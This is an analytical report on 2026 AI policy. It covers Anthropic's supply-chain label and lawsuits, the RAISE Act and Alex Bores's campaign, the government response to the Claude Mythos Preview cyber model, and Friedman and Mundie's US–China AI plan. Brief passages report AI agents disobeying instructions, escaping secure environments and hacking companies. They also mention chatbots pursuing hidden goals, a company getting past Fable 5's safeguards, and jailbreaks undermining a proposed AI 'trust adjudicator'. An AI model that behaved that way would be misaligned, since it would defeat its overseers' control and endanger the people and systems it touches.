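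Ball's criticism was harder for Republicans to dismiss than the AGI warning that Buchanan, a Biden official, had given a year earlier. Ball was attacking an administration he had served, and he expected his essay on the dispute to make him "a lot of enemies on the right". He also disagreed strongly with the AI safety community, so nobody could easily call him its spokesman. His claim was also easier to check, because listeners could compare Hegseth's announcement with the law rather than having to trust a forecast, as they had with Buchanan.

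This advantage had limits. Ball described himself as a classical liberal with scepticism of state power "in my DNA", so his conclusion was less surprising than it seems from his job history. And most of Klein's Democratic followers already doubted Hegseth before they heard from a former Trump adviser.

Press reports said that Amodei had told Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, to call Anthropic before using Claude against incoming missiles. Klein and Ball each said that people in the room had told them this never happened, and listeners heard only that side of the dispute. Michael later stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans. His statement, as the court described it, didn't mention missiles, so both accounts may be true.

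### What happened to the label

Hegseth made the label official on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result from the district court in California.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on buying technology for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
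| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product, whatever their motive |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the label | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label upheld, 2–1 |
| Reason for the label | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

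In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In Washington, the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deceptive acts, not a contractor openly insisting on its terms.

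The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

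No official or judge is known to have credited Ball or Klein with any part of this. Lin relied on officials' own posts, emails and memos for her account of the facts and her finding of retaliation. She also cited briefs from trade associations and from 38 people who work in AI, but did not cite Ball or any columnist. Lin agreed with Ball that Hegseth couldn't order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, but she reached that conclusion by reading the statute, as he had.

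Ball's arguments also reached people in other ways. He had published his essay before he spoke to Klein. He made the same case on The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) on 9 March, and discussed the dispute with the EconTalk host Roberts (2026) three days later. By 25 March Wiblin (2026) was using the phrase "corporate murder" on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and he could have picked it up from any of these. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, submitted a brief directly to the D.C. Circuit, which is listed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court's order of 8 April refusing to suspend the label.

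The administration was divided over its ban on Anthropic. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But officials had a stronger reason to reconsider than Klein's podcast, since several agencies wanted Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

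The court papers do contain evidence about a different Times interview, in which Amodei discussed AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons on 12 February, two weeks before the ban. The government included the interview in the official record of its reasons for the label. Michael's memo in the same record complained that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is rare documentary evidence that an interview reached the government, although government lawyers assemble such records and Hegseth may never have read the interview himself. If Lin is right about the motive, Anthropic's public statements helped bring on the punishment. The Washington court agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech but found that it hadn't caused the ban.

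### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked as a data scientist at Palantir before he won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. In 2026 he ran for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Klein (2026) interviewed him for an hour and a half in *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?*, an episode released on 21 April.

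Bores is best known for the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Odd Lots' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop* (18 December 2025) described the bill as covering labs that spent more than $100 million on a final training run. These labs would have to publish safety plans and disclose critical safety incidents, and they couldn't release a model that failed their own safety tests.

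The final law instead covers frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), they must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in the last two weeks of December 2025, about four months before Klein interviewed Bores, so the interview can't have helped to pass it. The interview also didn't prompt Bores's proposal for an "AI dividend", which would share some of AI companies' profits with the public. Axios reported the plan the day before the episode, in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores told Axios the plan was urgent because the chance to act would disappear once AI had displaced many workers and concentrated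 wealth.

### The campaign against Bores

The interview could still have helped Bores as a candidate. His main opponent, apart from rival candidates, was Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million that had begun targeting him in late 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. According to The Big Interview's *Silicon Valley Is Spending Millions to Stop One of Its Own*, the group's funders included OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

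The committee's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir. Klein opened *Ezra Klein interviews Alex Bores* by asking why a founder of Palantir would pay for them. He said that Bores had worked there but that the rest of the attack was untrue. As well as relaying a warning, Klein was now defending a candidate two months before an election.

The Greek site hashmag.gr (2026) put the cost of the "proxy war" over Bores at $27 million. The phrase suggests the figure includes money spent to help him as well as to defeat him. Some of his support came from the AI safety community. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an essay on an effective altruism forum by a donor who had given him the legal maximum, urged others to donate.

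Bores lost the crowded Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman (Strauss, 2026, *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*). Klein's interview may have won Bores some votes, but it may have brought in more donations than votes, since most of Klein's listeners live outside Manhattan. No published figures separate its effect from that of Bores's other interviews, including one in May with a panel of local journalists (The New York Editorial Board, 2026, *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*).

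Klein's interviews could also have led other states to copy New York's law. Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026 and also required annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The dates allow for some influence, but there is no other evidence of it. Illinois legislators could instead have followed California's law, which had been in force since January and also makes developers publish safety frameworks.

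### Where Ball and Bores disagree

Ball and Bores both expect AI to become very powerful, but they disagree about whom to restrain. Ball is most afraid of the state, because it can jail and kill people. He told Klein that companies, not the government, should decide what values their models have, and that the government should be very cautious about some of its own uses of AI. Bores wants the state to supervise the companies and to share out some of their profits.

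Ball and Bores also have different ideas of what AI policy is for. Ball said it was "way too focused" on rules for AI systems and the companies that build them. He called testing for catastrophic risks important but only a small part of the problem. He was more concerned that AI could let a government enforce every law against everyone, because the legal system depends on imperfect enforcement. He would rely mainly on markets and the courts to control the companies, with a person who can be sued or prosecuted for whatever an AI agent does. Bores chose to regulate the companies directly, with published plans, deadlines and fines.

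Ball and Bores may disagree less about the RAISE Act itself. Ball didn't mention it to Klein, and a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't let officials choose a model's values. The earlier ban on releasing models that failed safety tests is closer to the kind of government control he fears, although the labs would have run the tests themselves.

Ball also called many people in the AI safety community "profoundly naive" about policy, while members of that community were raising money for Bores. The two guests had quite different political philosophies, but their interviews covered some of the same opponents. Klein told Ball that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC, and six weeks later he discussed the committee that Brockman had helped fund against Bores. Klein himself put the Pentagon's arguments to Ball, but he had no guest from the Pentagon on that episode and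 no guest from Leading the Future on the Bores episode.

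## Columns and company briefings after Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Several agencies wanted Claude Mythos Preview despite the ban on Anthropic, and the model led the Trump administration to move towards the AI oversight it had rejected a year earlier. Thomas Friedman also wrote an urgent column in response to the model. Anthropic was already briefing officials when he wrote it, so the order of events helps to separate the column's effect from that of the company's briefings.

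### The announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

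Hackers could use the same ability to attack those systems. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped they would repair the flaws before similar models spread, and offered them up to $100 million in free use.

### Who knew before the column

Fortune had revealed the model on 26 March after finding internal Anthropic documents in an unsecured data store, according to Saul, who edits the politics newsletter Tangle. Three days later, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "privately warning top government officials" that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. On 10 April, Fortune (2026) wrote that these warnings had begun at least a month earlier. It cited Axios, but the Axios report was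 only 12 days old and gave no starting date.

An Anthropic official said the company had briefed senior people across the government before the limited release. Some worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and others at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Anthropic's Jack Clark defended the briefings even though his company was suing the administration. "The government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Cyber Daily.

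Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies about a week before the release, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). The Wall Street Journal later described what was probably the same call, in an article that SarkariForms reposted as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Vance told the executives that the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The Journal dated the call to April and listed some different participants, so there may have been two calls, one of them after Friedman's column. But the Journal traced Vance's concern partly to a White House briefing and didn't mention a column.

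On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

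The bankers met on the day of the announcement that Friedman wrote about, but the press learned of the meeting only on 9 and 10 April. His column was out by 8 April, when the newsletter NextDraft linked to it in *Restraint Constraint*. Anyone following the news would have seen the column first and might have wrongly concluded that Friedman had alarmed the Treasury.

### What Friedman wrote

The Times headlined Friedman's column "Anthropic's Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign". In the column, reprinted as *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* (Friedman, 2026), he said he would normally have been writing about the war with Iran but wanted to interrupt himself.

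He insisted that the announcement was "not a publicity stunt". As evidence, he wrote that representatives of leading technology companies had been "in private conversation with the Trump administration" about the security implications. He attributed this to "technologists involved" and named neither them nor the officials. The talks were weaker evidence than he suggested, since a company promoting its product would also have reason to talk to officials. They weren't much of a revelation either, since Axios had reported Anthropic's warnings ten days earlier and Anthropic's announcement mentioned its discussions with the government.

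Friedman's other sources were Anthropic's written statement and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research director whom he calls his technology tutor. Mundie wanted to limit the new models to responsible governments and companies, and to use the delay to repair important software. Project Glasswing was already a private-sector version of both steps. Mundie also wanted the US to work with China and other countries on protected networks for critical services. Friedman did not quote any government officials, independent security researchers or people who doubted Anthropic.

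The column also went further than Anthropic, its main source. Friedman wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area", whereas Anthropic had said only that AI could beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. He also imagined children taking down the power grid after school.

If the technologists who spoke to Friedman were taking part in the talks, the officials there had heard the warning before his readers did. The column would then have resulted from the companies' direct access to officials, and would be a sign that officials were already alarmed.

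### The government's response

| Date in 2026 | Event | Before the column? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Fortune reveals the model | Yes |
| By 29 March | Anthropic warns senior officials | Yes |
| About 31 March | Vance and Bessent question technology executives | Yes |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs | Yes |
| By 8 April | Friedman's column appears | |
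| 14 April | White House budget office tells agencies it is preparing for them to use Mythos | No |
| 17 April | White House chief of staff meets Anthropic's chief executive | No |
| 21 May | Trump postpones an executive order on AI | No |
| 2 June | Trump signs a narrower order | No |
| 12 June | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two newer models | No |
| 30 June | White House lifts the controls | No |

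The White House started a response across several agencies within days of learning about the model, according to The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). Dean Ball told the newspaper that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this".

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent met Dario Amodei on 17 April, and both sides called the meeting productive. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and added, "They're succeeding" (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026). By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's supply-chain label (Axios,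 *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, 2026).

In May the administration was considering government review of new models before release, an idea it had abandoned when it dropped Biden's order. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to Mythos. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more companies use Mythos.

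Like Anthropic, financial institutions had direct access to officials. Bessent took a larger role in AI policy after they warned him that advanced models could endanger the systems that move money between banks, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). He was soon complaining privately that the White House's top cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). He evidently considered the matter urgent without needing a columnist to persuade him.

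Private calls seem to have changed two later decisions. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China (Fortune (2026)). He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology leaders (Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026)). Under the version he signed on 2 June, companies can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026)).

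On 11 June Amazon called officials to say that it had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released to the public. At least five other companies called too. By the next night the government had acted and Anthropic had shut the model down, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's own access to officials didn't prevent the shutdown, although a source close to the company said it had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection.

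Both decisions come much closer to demonstrated policy influence than anything known about Friedman's column. The Journal, Axios and Semafor attributed the government's response to briefings, phone calls and worried banks, and none mentioned Friedman.

### Whether the danger was overstated

In the first days, almost all the public evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic. Saul scoffed at Friedman's power-grid scene for this reason, and pointed out that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is excellent publicity. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". In July an anonymous industry figure who had used the model told the Washington Examiner that some public statements "were exaggerated" and that nobody could simply order Mythos to break into critical systems (*Security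 expert*, 2026). Even Rob Wiblin, whose video on Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

The doubters' best evidence concerns finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching.

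Epoch AI found a clearer advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. Across about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported a real advance. The model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had given the model access to it. Mythos failed a second simulation focused on industrial technology, the test closest to Friedman's power grid example. But the institute has since tested the version that Glasswing partners received in April, and it completed this simulation in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI.

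Saul had said he would take the threat seriously if Anthropic's partners started scrambling to respond. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Friedman was therefore right that the problem was urgent, but wrong to suggest that children could cause a blackout by accident, since even in the British tests experts directed the model against undefended networks.

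### What a column could still add

A column can reach people the companies haven't briefed. In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) called it one of the first such briefings for lawmakers. A congressional aide could have read Friedman almost three weeks earlier. Megan McArdle in The Washington Post and Matteo Wong in The Atlantic were among the other writers who took up the subject that week.

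Columns can also create public pressure. An official can quietly shelve a private warning, but ignoring it becomes riskier once voters and colleagues have read about it. In April the administration was already acting, so pressure could at most have made it harder for officials to stop, and it didn't prevent Trump from narrowing his order.

A columnist can give officials a shared vocabulary for a technical problem. Friedman compared the moment to the start of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Hassett used a different comparison in May, likening the planned review of AI models to the approval of new drugs. Vance's examples of hospitals and water plants resemble Friedman's, but Vance probably used them first.

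The administration also needed political protection to change its position, because Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris the year before. Friedman could offer little, since few Republican insiders trust the Times. Sacks was more useful because he was a prominent critic of Anthropic but still said that its warning about hacking was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

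A Times column gives better political cover to Democrats than to Republicans. In August, five Democratic senators cited the June shutdown and demanded details of what they called the administration's "unpredictable approach" to overseeing AI (Fortune, 2026). By then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft from the administration and sent edits.

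## Thomas Friedman, Craig Mundie and the US–China talks on AI

In his April column on Mythos, Friedman took much of his argument from Craig Mundie, who wanted the US to work with China to protect critical services. Seven months earlier, Friedman had published a far more ambitious plan that he and Mundie devised, and he returned to the subject before President Trump's 2026 summits with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The two governments began talking about AI, but they adopted almost nothing specific to the plan, and many other people had been asking for talks.

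### A column written with its source

Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-wrote *Genesis*, a book on AI, with former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a September 2025 Times column, Friedman called Mundie his "friend and AI adviser" and "a partner in forming our thesis". He wrote much of the column as "we", although he alone signed it.

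Columnists usually keep more distance from their sources than Friedman kept from Mundie. Klein pressed Buchanan on what the government should do, and Douthat told Kokotajlo that his timetable looked too fast. Friedman had worked out the argument with Mundie, so he could not question it as an outsider. He raised the obvious political objection himself ("Friedman, are you crazy?"), but he quoted no AI researcher who disagreed with Mundie. To his credit, he told readers that the two had worked together.

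Their argument began with trade. They expected AI to spread into every product, from toasters to pacemakers, and to collect data. Friedman imagined that the world's best artificial hip was Chinese and used Chinese AI to learn how its owner moved. He would refuse it unless the two countries had agreed on common ethical rules for such devices. American officials already distrusted TikTok because of the data it gathers, and he thought every product containing AI would soon raise the same suspicion. In March 2025 he had described to economists in Beijing a nightmare in which the two countries could trade only American soybeans and Chinese soy sauce.

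The other part of the argument was that criminals and terrorists would get powerful AI too, and that AI systems might start to act on their own. Friedman thought that neither the United States nor China could handle these threats alone, so they should compete to build the best AI while cooperating to prevent the worst outcomes.

Friedman had been worried about AI for some time. In *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.* (2024), he wrote that AGI was likely to emerge within four years and gave this as a reason to elect Kamala Harris. The column is unlikely to have helped him with the administration he was now trying to advise.

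### How the trust adjudicator would work

Mundie started from the premise that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow. Every AI system that the US and China built together would contain a "trust adjudicator", which Friedman compared to an internal referee. The adjudicator would check that each action, whether initiated by a person or the machine, was safe and ethical before the system carried it out.

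The adjudicator would check the law first. Nearly every country bans theft, fraud and murder, so Mundie thought existing laws could supply many of the rules it needed. An AI system would follow the laws of the country that hosted it, wherever its developer was based, so neither the United States nor China would have to adopt the other's laws.

Where no law applied, the adjudicator would use shared moral principles such as honesty, fairness and respect for life. Friedman and Mundie call these principles "doxa", a Greek term for beliefs that a community shares, even if nobody has written them down. Suppose the software in the Chinese hip is about to send a record of an American patient's movements to a server in China. The adjudicator would check whether an American law prohibited this and, if none did, whether the transfer was dishonest or unfair.

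About six months before the column appeared, Mundie and colleagues used 200 fables from two countries to train a language model in simple moral reasoning. Mundie told Friedman that the experiment was small but promising, and Friedman reported no test results.

To agree on the details, Mundie wanted the two governments to copy the nuclear arms talks between the US and the Soviet Union. They would set up three working groups:

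- a technical group, to apply the trust tests across different models and platforms
- a legal group, to draft rules for use within and between countries
- a diplomatic group, to bring in other countries and protect members from those that stayed out

The members would form a "zone of trusted AI". Anyone who wanted to trade with them or connect to their systems would have to comply.

Mundie, who took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI between American and Chinese experts, said the Chinese often seemed far more worried about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government. Friedman didn't name the dialogue or its Chinese members, so readers couldn't judge how close those members were to anyone with power in Beijing.

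### Objections to the plan

The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell thought Friedman's claims lacked scientific evidence and relied too much on Mundie and press reports, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. Friedman had written that AI models learned to translate without anyone programming them to, and that chatbots pursue hidden goals. Mitchell replied that training data could explain both.

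Her point about translation was well supported, since Friedman himself wrote that the models had trained on text in several languages. Her point about hidden goals has held up less well. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, noted that by September 2026 there had been a string of reports of AI agents disobeying instructions, breaking out of supposedly secure environments and hacking into companies. Such behaviour is dangerous even if training data explains it.

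The adjudicator has more serious technical problems. It would need to understand a powerful AI's actions very well to judge every one of them, and somebody would have to make sure the adjudicator itself was trustworthy. The plan therefore assumes that developers can already build the kind of reliable AI they are struggling to build. People would also try to trick the adjudicator. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a July 2026 essay, quotes the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris as saying that no one knows how to stop jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

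Criminals could also avoid the adjudicator. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can modify it. Friedman had warned in the same column that such models could help someone poison a region's seeds. A Chinese hip manufacturer might install an adjudicator to avoid losing access to American customers, but a hacker would have no such incentive.

The first political objection is that the United States and China do not trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposed shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. Mundie's plan depends on trust much more. An American who distrusts the Chinese software in an artificial hip has little reason to trust a referee that Chinese engineers helped to build.

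Others questioned the comparison with arms control, which Yang (2026) rejected in the title of *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Friedman himself had given a good reason to doubt it when he pointed out that a few governments own all the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies around the world are building AI. Two presidents can't dismantle a model by agreement, as they can their own missiles, once thousands of people have copied it.

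Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, supported talks but thought a grand bargain to ease the AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable. Singer, a fellow at the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, blamed the failure of the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, on mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. Mundie's separate working groups might have helped, because each side would have had to send technical experts to the technical group.

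Friedman admitted that a shared framework might be impossible. He answered sceptics by asking what the world would look like in five years without one.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

In early May 2026, Friedman described in *Trump is the one without the cards at the poker table* how Iran had damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf with drones that cost $35,000 each. Mundie told him that AI would make such lopsided attacks much easier. Computers and the internet had made trained attackers more powerful, but AI agents could make that training unnecessary.

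A week before Trump flew to Beijing, Friedman made his case for cooperation in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026). A shortened version in the Oman Observer, *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), includes his comparison with President Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which led the two countries to side against the Soviet Union. Mundie argued that AI had now given them another common problem. For years, neither country had dared to shut down the other's power grid for fear of retaliation. That threat doesn't deter a small group with an AI agent, because the group has no grid to lose.

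The request was now much smaller. Mundie wanted the two countries to cooperate "if only on this narrow issue" of cyberattacks by AI agents, and Friedman added that they should work with seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Friedman didn't mention the trust adjudicator, doxa or the working groups. He reported that AI was already expected to be on the summit agenda, so he was supporting a plan officials had made without him.

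The summit, from 13 to 15 May, was mainly about trade, and even American controls on chip exports were a minor topic, according to Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. The summit also led to a formal dialogue on AI safety, which NonZero called one of its "undercelebrated fruits". By July this dialogue seemed to be confined to cybersecurity, much as Mundie had suggested.

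### The Washington summit and the November talks

Just before Xi visited Washington in late September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. On 23 September the Argentine newspaper La Nación ran a new column by Friedman, *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026), which urged Trump and Xi to cooperate before a crisis forced them to. Friedman opened the column with Trump's 2020 prediction that the coronavirus would miraculously go away by April.

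The White House published the results two days later. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". The words "next meeting" suggest that the dialogue continued the talks that had followed the Beijing summit. Both Berkowitz and *Trump, Xi y el teléfono rojo de la IA* (Perfil, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

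Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the two countries shared a risk but that competition between them remained a concern. Jeffrey Prescott was harsher, writing for the same Carnegie blog as Singer that Trump had had a chance to address AI safety and "threw Xi a party instead".

The Uruguayan newspaper El País ran Friedman's next column on 1 October. In *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA*, Friedman (2026) accused AI companies in both countries of hiding how little they understood their own models.

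Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. In *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, published that month, Friedman (2026) predicted that both countries would fully grasp the scale of AI in 2027.

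### The plan and the outcome compared

| What Friedman and Mundie proposed | What the two governments had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A trust adjudicator in every AI system built together | Nothing |
| National laws as the first filter | Nothing |
| Shared moral principles where no law applies | No general principles, though both sides spoke of keeping humans in control |
| Technical, legal and diplomatic working groups | One dialogue on risks and benefits, with no announced working groups |
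| A "zone of trusted AI" that other countries could join | Nothing |
| Cooperation against cyberattacks by AI agents (added in May 2026) | A dialogue that seems to have begun with cybersecurity |
| A role for seven AI companies (added in May 2026) | No formal role |

The two countries moved in different directions on the zone of trusted AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization without the US, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The Trump administration instead worked through the G20 group of large economies. The G20's ministers, including China's, issued a joint statement in September that promoted innovation and worker training rather than a common test of trustworthiness.

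Friedman's proposal on cyberattacks comes closest to what the governments delivered, but it is from his May column, which asked for much less than the September 2025 plan. The governments delivered almost none of that earlier plan.

The most concrete result, the channel for AI incidents, doesn't appear in either column. It is closer to a proposal from Kyle Chan, a China expert at the Brookings Institution think tank. Before the Beijing summit, Chan called for official channels on AI risks, nonbinding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). The similarity doesn't show that Chan influenced the agreement either, since the Cold War hotline made such a channel an obvious idea.

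### Other people who wanted talks

MacCarthy and Schonander named Friedman as part of "a growing chorus" in favour of cooperation. The others included the author Sebastian Mallaby, several academics and AI researchers, and David Meale, a former deputy head of the US embassy in Beijing. This is evidence that Friedman's columns reached people who work on policy, and Schonander is a former State Department diplomat. But neither MacCarthy nor Schonander was in government, and they presented Friedman as one supporter among many, not as the person who had persuaded them.

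Experts were also meeting without a columnist's prompting. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander say that such meetings helped to prepare the official talks in Geneva. Mundie took part in a similar dialogue. If his ideas reached Chinese officials at all, they could have done so through that dialogue, without anyone in Beijing reading the Times.

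By the summer of 2026, some of the support came from people the Trump administration was more likely to listen to. Harris, a well-known China hawk, said that a treaty with China was "going to have to be on the table". He reasoned that the US could risk holding back dangerous models for testing only if China couldn't use the delay to catch up. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a commentary in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to negotiate a strong agreement when Xi came to Washington. A week before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries had plenty to discuss even though they weren't ready to slow down.

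AI companies and their staff added to the pressure that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) says it probably reached a much larger audience than his earlier essays. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Amodei, Sam Altman and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio then addressed the United Nations Security Council in the week of the summit. According to Perfil, Trump dined with Xi and with the chief executive who had asked him to slow down.

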